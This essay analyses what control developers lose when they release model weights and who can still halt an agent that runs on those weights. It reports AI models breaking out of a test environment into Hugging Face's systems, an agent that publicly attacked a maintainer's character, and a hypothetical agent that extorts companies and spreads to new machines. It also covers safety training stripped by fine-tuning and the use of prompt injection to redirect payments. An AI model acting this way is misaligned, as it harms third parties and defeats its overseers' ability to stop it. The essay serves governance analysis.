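# Open-weight models and whether anyone can halt agents built on them

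## What control does a developer lose when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it outputs. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, the organisation that trained it, or with the developer's partners, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People often call models like Llama 4 "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. This hardly matters for control, since anyone who has the weights can run the model.

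The developer of a closed model keeps it on computers that it owns or rents, so it can monitor how people use the model, change it, or turn it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses this control over every copy that others download. The loss matters more now that people use these models to build agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and now that the models are good. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

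### What an agent consists of

Weights are files that do nothing until a computer runs the model. The computer loads the weights into memory, converts the input text into numbers, and uses the weights in a long series of calculations to get a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A large model needs powerful hardware. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). But Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that distributes weights for download), gives instructions for one common method that takes only two commands. The first installs a serving program, and the second starts the model on the user's own machine.

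An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools, credentials and a goal. Suppose a small firm wants an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The software sends the model a text containing the goal and a list of available tools: read the mailbox, look up an order, make a payment. The model outputs a line in a fixed format requesting one of them. The software carries out the request with the firm's mailbox password or bank key, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop runs until the model outputs that the job is done or something interrupts it. The model itself only produces text, and a program on some computer acts on that text with permissions from the deployer, the person or organisation that started the agent.

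The developer controls only some of these parts, even when it hosts the model.

| Part of the agent | Who controls it if the developer hosts the model | Who controls it if the deployer uses released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Anyone with a copy |
| Computer that runs the model | Developer or its cloud partner | Deployer, or a host that the deployer pays |
| Controlling software | Usually the deployer; sometimes the developer, if it sells a finished agent | Deployer |
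| Tools and credentials | Deployer | Deployer |
| Computer from which the agent acts | Usually the deployer | Deployer or its host |

A developer that hosts a model can cut off an agent that uses it. Each step of the agent needs new output from the model, so each step sends a request to the developer's servers, and if the developer refuses, the agent can't continue with that model. When an agent runs on downloaded weights, its requests don't go to the developer, so the developer can't refuse them. Switching from a hosted model to a downloaded one can be easy. The serving program on the K3 page accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so software written for a hosted model may need little more than a new address.

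### Five properties of open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones:

- Access is broader. A developer can try to restrict who gets the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce, as Meta's release of the first LLaMA showed in March 2023.
- Users can customise the model far more, for instance by compressing it or by fine-tuning it (further training that changes how an existing model behaves).
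- Users can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, without sending data to the developer.
- The developer cannot rescind access once the weights are widely available.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate what people do with the model.

The benefits and losses on this list are hard to separate. When a hospital runs a model on its own machines to keep patients' records from outsiders, the developer cannot see those records either. Kapoor and colleagues count this kind of privacy among the main attractions of open weights.

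### Monitoring, updates and accounts

A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. Toh and Jain (2026) give roughly this list in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and add that a download removes each of these controls "with respect to that copy". The developer still has them over the copies on its own servers, and may have some influence over copies that other companies host. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore seems to go slightly too far in writing as if none of these controls existed once weights are public.

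A developer that hosts its own model can log every request. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a downloaded model can run: a user's own computer or cluster, a general cloud service such as Google Cloud, and a dedicated model-hosting platform such as Together. The developer sees nothing by default in any of them. The company running a dedicated platform knows which models it hosts, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it, but there is no such company involved when users run the model on their own machines.

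A developer can update a hosted model for all its users because they share it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily) and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and could not have withdrawn in the same way. The paper reports that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

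The comparison concerns what OpenAI could do, and Casper and colleagues do not report the same fault in gpt-oss-120b. If evaluators had found one, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but it would not have known how many people it had to persuade, or who they were. The download figure is a loose guide to how many copies exist, because an automated system may download the same files many times, and a single download can be copied any number of times.

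Closing an account is the developer's most precise control, because it cuts off one user without affecting the others. A developer that notices an agent on its service breaking into other people's systems can cancel the key the agent uses to send requests. It can't do this to someone running a downloaded model, who needs no account with the developer. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts enforceable restrictions on users as one advantage of giving access through a programming interface, and on balance finds open release riskier. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

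### Withdrawing a model: Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The remaining control is to withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 to comply with a US export-control directive. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. The directive, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

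The outage lasted until 1 July for most people. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also used its ability to update the service. The directive followed a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Customers could not keep Fable 5 as it was.

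Kimi K3 first appeared on 16 July. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* recounts that it ran only on Moonshot's own platform until the 27th. During those eleven days, Moonshot could have switched K3 off for everyone, just as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. The same US directive might have had trouble compelling a Chinese company to do so, but that is a problem of jurisdiction. Supposing that an American company had made K3 helps isolate what releasing the weights changes.

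If that company had received an identical order from 27 July onwards, it could have closed its own service and taken down its page on Hugging Face, but it could have done nothing about the copies already downloaded. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, the day after the release, that developers around the world, including in the United States, could now use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Checking customers' nationality would not have helped, because the foreign nationals would no longer have been the company's customers.

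The government could have sent further orders to other companies. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on release day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Given the hardware K3 needs, cutting off the large hosts might have ended much of its use. It would not have stopped a university or company that had both the files and the machines to run them.

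Even after a model is completely withdrawn, other models may still have the ability that caused the alarm. Anthropic, which was contesting the grounds for the order, reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration at issue.

### Why taking down the download does not recall the model

Recalling a model means removing every copy of it from use, and taking it off a hub is not enough to do that. The release of Mixtral 8x7B shows why. The French company Mistral AI published the model in December 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link on X. People downloading a file through BitTorrent pass pieces of it to one another, so distribution does not depend on a central server. Even if Mistral had deleted its post an hour later, others could have kept downloading the model as long as a few people with the complete files kept sharing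 them.

A developer can't fully withdraw a model it has released on a hub. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer and the distribution channels can stop further access through those channels, but users can still share the weights over peer-to-peer networks, even if the developer objects. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. They still see some use in removing a model from hubs, because this makes it harder to find and puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still get a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

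### Licences, new versions and bundled safeguards

The licence terms that developers attach to their weights give them some control, but cannot stop a program that is already running. K3's licence lets anyone copy, modify, run and redistribute the model for free, provided the use is lawful. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The licence has no clause letting Moonshot revoke this permission at will. The revenue condition gives Moonshot leverage over large, visible hosts, which have contracts and reputations to protect. Against others, a developer can enforce a licence only if it can find the breach and go to court over it, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that malicious users can ignore the restrictions.

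A developer can release a new version that fixes a flaw, but the gpt-oss-120b case suggests that users may keep running the old one. Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt their fixes. Some deployers will not hear of the new version, others will put off testing it, and a deployer who likes the flaw will keep the old files on purpose.

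People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards that come with the model. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Users can't reach these programs on the developer's servers, but anyone who runs the model locally can leave them out, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. Other safeguards are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can remove these. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the developer offers it as a service, but the developer can then detect the attempt and cut the customer off. With open weights, Casper and colleagues think the most one can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The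 developer has to do that work before release, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

### Halting an agent and recalling a model

Halting an agent means stopping one running agent, which requires control over some part of its loop. A person can end the controlling program, cancel the agent's passwords, or shut down the computer that runs the model. Recalling the underlying model requires reaching every copy, including those nobody has a record of.

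The developer of a closed model can halt an agent's use of it by closing an account, and can recall the model by ceasing to serve it, as Anthropic did on 12 June. Once the weights are public, nobody can dependably recall the model, and the developer has no special power to halt an agent on someone else's machine. The agent's deployer, and often a host, can still halt it by taking away the software, credentials or hardware it depends on. This leaves the weights in place, so the deployer can restart the agent from the same files.

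## Does the loss of control justify keeping weights closed?

The main parties to this debate agree that a developer cannot undo a release. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (GovAI, 2023) that there is no "undo" function if serious harm follows. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, also treats release as irreversible in practice. Even the companies that campaigned for open weights in July 2026 concede, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

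Loss of control cannot by itself settle whether weights should stay closed, because a developer loses just as much control over a harmless model as over a dangerous one. But it does make a mistaken release permanent, so the dispute is about how much needs to be known about a model before its release, and whether the burden of proof should fall on those who want to publish it or those who want to stop them.

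### GovAI's case for caution

Seger and colleagues worry about models that could cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society, for instance by helping non-experts obtain biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached this level, but the next generation might.

Users can change an open-weight model after its release, so the developer has to test beforehand what they could turn it into, as well as the original model. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code, and fine-tuning can undo safety training and add dangerous abilities.

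Released weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. The method also worked against the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Most people who download a model mean no harm, but they pass its flaws on when they build products with it. One common flaw is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. An agent that handles a firm's invoices might then obey a line in a supplier's email telling it to pay a different account. Fixes may never reach these products. Users of ordinary open-source software often fail to install patches, and Seger and colleagues argue that model users have even less reason to install them, because a software patch usually makes a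 program better for its user, while a safety patch for a model often removes an ability the user may want to keep.

Malicious users can run a released model without paying the high cost of training it. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama-2-70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, based on 1.72 million hours of chip time at $1 to $2 an hour. Running it takes two of the same chips, which together rent for about $4 an hour, so $1.7 million would pay for 48 years of continuous use. Today's largest models need more chips. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill the memory of at least twenty, which would rent for roughly $40 an hour if the 2023 price still held. That is still little money for a criminal group, and some attacks may need only a few successful outputs.

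### GovAI's alternatives and recommendations

Seger and colleagues think developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, mainly through structured access. This means letting people use or study a model under conditions, without handing over its weights. A developer could give vetted researchers an interface that allows fine-tuning and closer inspection. It could also release a model in stages, offering larger and larger versions through its own service and watching how people misuse each one before it publishes anything.

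Seger and colleagues also suggest letting vetted recipients download the weights. This seems the weakest alternative, since a single leak has the same result as open release. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved, and the weights leaked a week later. All these arrangements also let the developer favour friendly researchers, so Seger and colleagues propose that a body representing several interests decide who gets access.

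The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that opening certain very capable models would be too dangerous, "at least initially".
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including how others might modify the model.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits at lower risk.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should jointly work out when each component of a model, such as its weights or training code, is safe to release.
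5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines.

The words "at least initially" matter because a model may become safe to release later, once society has better defences against it. Seger and colleagues call open release valuable in most cases, and they say they are not claiming that any existing model was too risky.

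### The NTIA and marginal risk

President Biden commissioned the NTIA report in an executive order of October 2023. It covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health. The agency took 332 public comments and built its analysis on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

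- It is greater with open weights than with comparable closed models.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

Restricting a new open model that can explain how to make a toxin achieves little if a search engine or an older open model gives the same explanation. The NTIA found in 2024 that no model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did.

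Comparing each model with the weights already public means that every release raises the baseline for the next, since nobody can withdraw those weights. A series of releases that each add little marginal risk could therefore end with a model that nobody would have been willing to publish at the start. The NTIA warns that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

The NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the release of weights, which might keep dangerous tools from malicious users but would hamper safety research and could drive investment abroad. Restrictions would also do little good if other countries kept publishing weights. The second was to accept or even subsidise openness, which would burden developers least but leave officials less able to understand new risks. The agency preferred the third, which was to leave weights unrestricted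 for now while the government monitored the risks and prepared to intervene.

Officials would do this by auditing models and funding research, comparing the results with thresholds set in advance, and restricting access or taking other measures if a model crossed one. The report's example is a model that helps people build weapons. Officials would track how much expertise a person needs to build a weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

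GovAI and the NTIA both want to test the most capable models before release, and neither thought the evidence of its day justified a ban. They differ over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. GovAI in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a mistaken release can't be undone. The NTIA puts it on the government, partly because a ban would stop outsiders from gathering evidence that could show whether it was needed. The NTIA admits that this evidence might arrive only after someone has released the dangerous model, and that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

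### Is the policymaking runway long enough?

The NTIA's hope of getting evidence in time depends on the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining it. During that time, officials can test the closed models and restrict the release of open models with the same ability before anyone publishes one. In 2024 the agency expected open models to follow within "months or years", and asked the government to measure the gap.

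Governments seem to have little time to prepare, since the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* puts open models less than a year behind closed ones. The NTIA took about nine months, from October 2023 to July 2024, to produce a report that recommended gathering more evidence. A government that started work only when a closed model showed a dangerous ability might well still be consulting when an open model caught up. Governments would therefore need to have thresholds and legal powers ready beforehand.

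The runway also differs between abilities, which a single figure doesn't show. If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit demonstration behind the Fable 5 order, the runway for that ability had already ended by June 2026. Developers of open models may shorten the runway by learning from closed ones. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, that is, training K3 on Fable 5's outputs.

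The discussion of agents is the most outdated part of the NTIA's report. The executive order listed evasion of human control among the dangers to consider, and the agency addressed this in endnote 7. It wrote that agents could not yet perform complex or open-ended tasks independently, so the report could not "meaningfully discuss" loss of control in greater depth. It added that people with a model's weights can remove superficial safeguards and give the model more permissions than its developer intended.

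Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. OpenAI identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model among those involved (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Agents are now capable enough for loss of control to matter.

The intruding models were closed, so the incident does not show that open weights are more dangerous. By the NTIA's own reasoning, though, it is a warning about what open models will soon be able to do. If the gap of less than a year holds for this ability too, anyone will be able to download a model capable of a similar break-in by the summer of 2027. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports a related argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that increasingly capable open models become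 harder to control because developers can't revoke or update them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as The Next Web notes, would gain from a crackdown on open competitors.

### Outside scrutiny and competition

In July 2026, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups that support open-weight models asked it to use targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their letter, which called for American open-weight models as well as continued access to those "already available worldwide".

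Two days later 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, while Meta and Mistral build open models.

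The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine an open one. Seger and colleagues accept part of this, because interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs full or nearly full access. But they think much other testing can be done by sending inputs and reading outputs, or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's service. They also point out that outside researchers sometimes lack the computers to run the largest models.

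These substitutes may not work as well. When OpenAI offered prizes to members of the public who found faults in ChatGPT, it received over 1,500 submissions, but few seemed to add to what its own testers had found. Researchers who have the weights also don't need a developer's permission to study a question, while Seger and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who grants access can determine which questions researchers can study.

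The Nvidia letter argues that open weights increase competition and lower costs by letting many organisations build on advanced models without training their own. The NTIA agreed that open weights could help new firms build applications, but expected less effect on competition to develop the most advanced models, because developing them still takes vast resources.

Advocates often add that open weights "democratise" AI. Seger and colleagues reply that this can mean letting more people develop AI, use it, profit from it or govern it. Open weights help most with development, because many more people can adapt a model. They also let more people use AI, though most still need someone to build a convenient product. They spread profits to some extent, but the original developer can take outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire the people who made them. They help least with governance,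 because the public gains little say over what companies build or under what rules, and a company's decision to publish weights itself affects everyone.

Seger and colleagues suggest giving the public a say through citizens' assemblies, democratically selected oversight boards and regulation. Their reply seems right, but it isn't an argument for closed weights, because keeping weights closed doesn't by itself give the public more influence.

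### Privacy and defence

The NTIA counts the privacy of locally run models as a benefit, particularly for health care and finance. Seger and colleagues weigh three other benefits: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI.

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in shows how privacy can also help defenders. Its security team had more than 17,000 log entries to analyse. Fortune (2026) reports that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The material included the intruder's commands and exploits, and Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in The Stack). The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure, which also kept the attacker's data and any credentials in the logs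 inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident, according to SC Media.

GLM 5.2 helped the team understand the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the steps the company took to secure its systems, which included revoking and replacing the affected credentials. Still, the episode supports the letter's claim that defenders need capable models they can rely on. Structured access might have solved part of the problem if Anthropic had approved the team in advance for a version with fewer safeguards, but the team would still have had to send its logs to another company.

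Attackers can also use a model that doesn't refuse. In GovAI's reply to the defence argument, Seger and colleagues draw on work by Shevlane and Dafoe about when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. Open publication usually favours defenders in ordinary software, because a patch can close a hole completely and automatic updates can deliver it. Fixes for AI models tend to be partial, and nobody can make every user install them. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software.

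This argument is strongest for flaws in the model itself. Defenders who use an open model to find a hole in ordinary software can often patch it. The balance may therefore be better in cybersecurity than GovAI's general conclusion suggests, and worse for biological weapons, where no software update can protect the people at risk.

### Protection from cut-offs

A model that nobody can switch off also protects its users from losing access to it. The July letter comes close to this argument when it warns against dependence on one provider and calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off government limits on open weights, and finds this reasonable given what happened to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's customers lost for nearly three weeks. During the outage, security researchers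 and technology executives protested that the government's restrictions were harming efforts to protect the internet (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban*, 2026). A company that ran an open model on its own machines could have kept working.

GovAI's proposals for democratic control might not have helped those customers. Seger and colleagues want democratic governments to regulate developers, and in this case an elected government ordered the cut-off. It cited a security risk, so whether the cut-off was arbitrary depends on how serious that risk was.

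Open weights protect users from losing access to a model, most fully when they own enough hardware to run it. A host can still cut off users who rent hardware, though they can take the same weights to another host. People who misuse a model get this protection too. A developer that kept the power to cut them off could also cut off everyone else.

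## Who can still stop an agent that runs on released weights?

Suppose a freelance programmer sets up an agent to look for security flaws in small companies' public code, email the owners and offer to fix the flaws for a fee. The agent uses Kimi K3. Its controlling program runs on a machine the programmer rents from a cloud company. The program gets the model's outputs from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware and charges for each request. The agent also has an email account, an account on a code-sharing site and a payment card. After a week it starts breaking into the systems of companies that don't reply, copying their customer records and threatening to publish them.

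Moonshot AI can't cut the agent off, because the agent's requests don't go to Moonshot. Other parties control things that the agent needs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could interrupt a system like this: the model's output, the connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places. A halt at one may leave activity running at another, and no halt undoes what the agent has already done.

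### The deployer

The programmer has the most control. They can end the program, delete the rented machine, change the passwords, revoke the keys and cancel the card. They only need to know that something has gone wrong, but people often leave agents alone for days, so this programmer might first hear of the break-ins from a victim.

Ending the program may not stop the agent, because a scheduled task could restart it. If the agent has used the card to rent a second machine, a copy running there will continue until someone finds it. Also revoking the passwords and keys stops any second copy from using the same accounts. The programmer should save the logs before deleting the machine, since they may be the only record of which companies the agent broke into.

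Telling the agent to stop is less reliable than revoking its credentials. Perez points out that revoking a credential works whatever the model outputs, whereas an instruction is only one more thing for the model to take into account. Agents may also obey the wrong person. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges.

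### Hosts

The cloud company can shut down the machine that runs the program. It first has to identify the machine, and a victim can often help by supplying the network address behind the break-in and the time it happened. The company doesn't need to know that the program is an agent or which model it uses. After the shutdown, the programmer can start the program again on another company's machine.

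The inference provider can cancel the key the program uses to send requests. The agent then gets no more output from that provider, though actions the program has already started may still go ahead. This provider is harder for outsiders to identify than the cloud company, because victims see traffic from the program's machine but not the traffic between the program and the model.

Open weights also make it less effective for a provider to refuse a customer. Seven providers offered K3 on the day of its release, so the program may need only a new address and key to keep using the same model. Each provider would have to identify and refuse the customer separately. With a closed model, the developer and its few cloud partners could cut the customer off everywhere.

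The programmer could instead rent enough machines to run both the program and K3. One cloud company could then stop both at once, but it would be less likely to notice a problem, because it would see that the customer was using a lot of chips, but not what the model was producing.

### Model hubs

A hub can delete K3's page, but this doesn't stop the agent, because the inference provider already has a copy of the weights. Deleting the page at most makes K3 harder to set up on new machines. The hub would also have to find copies and altered versions that other people had uploaded. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

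Some hubs, such as Hugging Face, run models for customers as well as distributing files. When an agent relies on Hugging Face to run its model, Hugging Face can cut it off as any other host could.

### The services that the agent uses

The email provider, the code-sharing site and the card issuer can each close an agent's account based on the activity they see. They don't need to know who deployed the agent or where the model runs, so they can often act sooner than anyone else. The companies under attack can also block the agent's address and replace stolen passwords. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. The same defences could have worked against agents built on open weights.

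Agents can get around this approach by replacing what they lose. If a tool stops working, the agent may retry, use a different tool or find another way to do the task. An agent that loses its email account might open another with a provider that asks for little identification. A payment card is probably harder to replace, because issuers generally check who their customers are. Without money, the agent will eventually lose its rented machines too, though prepaid credit could keep them running for a while.

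### Police and courts

The police and courts mostly act through the other parties. A court can order a host to shut down a machine, and the police can seize hardware or arrest the deployer. They can also force a company to disclose who is behind an account, which victims generally can't do themselves.

Courts and agencies need evidence, and they need to know which company to approach and whether they have jurisdiction over it. An order against an American cloud company leaves a foreign inference provider free to keep serving the same customer. Perez finds that existing institutions can stop systems once the harm is visible, especially if it is public or widespread, but are much weaker when a catastrophe unfolds too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. The agent in this example could copy a company's customer records long before a judge read the application for an order.

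| Who | What they can switch off | What they must know first | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Program, rented machines, passwords, keys, card | That the agent is misbehaving | Machines and accounts that the agent set up unnoticed |
| Cloud company | The machine that runs the program | Which customer's machine is responsible | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
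| Inference provider | The agent's access to that provider's copy of the model | Which key the agent uses | The program, which can switch providers |
| Model hub | New downloads from its site | Which uploads contain the model | The agent |
| Email, code-sharing and payment services | The agent's account with them | Which account is misbehaving | The agent, with its other accounts |
| Police and courts | Whatever they can seize or order others to shut down | Who controls it, and where | Anything outside their jurisdiction |

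Someone who can stop a system may not do so. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. These incidents involve all kinds of AI, from deepfakes to vehicles, so the figure can't be applied directly to open-weight agents. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and the legal authority to stop harms such as fraud.

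### Rented and local hardware

If the programmer runs everything on their own machines, the cloud company and the inference provider can no longer stop the agent. The services can still close accounts, and the police can still seize the hardware if they find it. An internet or electricity company could cut off the building if it knew which one it was.

The NTIA observed in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. It raised this when considering legal measures such as takedown requests, which work better when a few identifiable companies hold the weights and the machines.

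Renting the twenty or so chips that Kimi K3 needs, for example, would cost $960 a day at the 2023 price, or about $29,000 a month, although fewer chips would be needed if they were newer ones with more memory. Someone who already owned the chips would mainly pay for electricity. If each chip drew 400 watts, the set would use 8 kilowatts, or about $38 of electricity a day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. An inference provider spreads such costs over many customers, so a deployer whose agent makes only occasional requests has a strong reason to use one.

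A small model needs far less. With 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each, the weights take up 4 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. A desktop computer drawing 300 watts around the clock would use less than $1.50 of electricity a day at the same price. Nobody outside the house would notice, and there would be no hosting company to send a takedown request to. A model this size would probably be much worse than K3 at breaking into companies, but it might be good enough to send threatening emails.

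The NTIA's point is therefore more useful for reducing a model's total use than for stopping a particular agent, which may not run on a host's machines. But an agent on local hardware usually needs accounts with outside services to affect other people, and those services can close the accounts wherever the model runs.

### When the deployer is unknown

In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in any new code. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own machines. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down, and that in practice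 it was impossible to find out whose computer one was running on.

Shambaugh publicly asked the deployer to get in touch. He also collected the agent's activity records from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but he couldn't tell from the records who had set it running. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the deployer and the underlying model as unknown.

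The deployer came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, this person had switched between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and had left it running for six days after the attack appeared. The deployer's post contained no identifying information, and the deployer did not respond when MIT Technology Review tried to make contact (Método Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*). The deployer finally halted the agent by deleting its virtual machine and virtual private server (Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*).

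This case shows that an anonymous deployer can prevent an agent's victim from stopping it, even when other companies may be supplying the models. The case is not evidence about released weights, because nothing shows that any of these models was open-weight.

Shambaugh's word "impossible" seems too strong, though. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account without knowing who owned it. Virtual private servers usually belong to hosting companies, so a host could probably have shut this one down, and a court could perhaps have traced the deployer through the companies' records. Shambaugh himself could do none of this. If the agent had run on the deployer's own computer with downloaded weights, investigators would have had fewer records to follow.

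### When the deployer is unwilling or absent

A deployer who intends the harm won't switch the agent off, and will try to replace whatever others take away. If the programmer in the first example wanted the extortion money, they could respond to each shutdown by opening new accounts and moving to another host. Because the weights are open, they could restart with exactly the same model each time. Hosts and services can make this slow and expensive, but the police would probably have to find the programmer to end it.

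The deployer might also fall ill or forget about the agent, leaving it unattended. If the agent runs on rented hardware, the host will shut the machine down when the payment card expires or the money runs out. An agent running a small model on a home computer could continue until the computer breaks or someone unplugs it.

### Agents that could copy themselves

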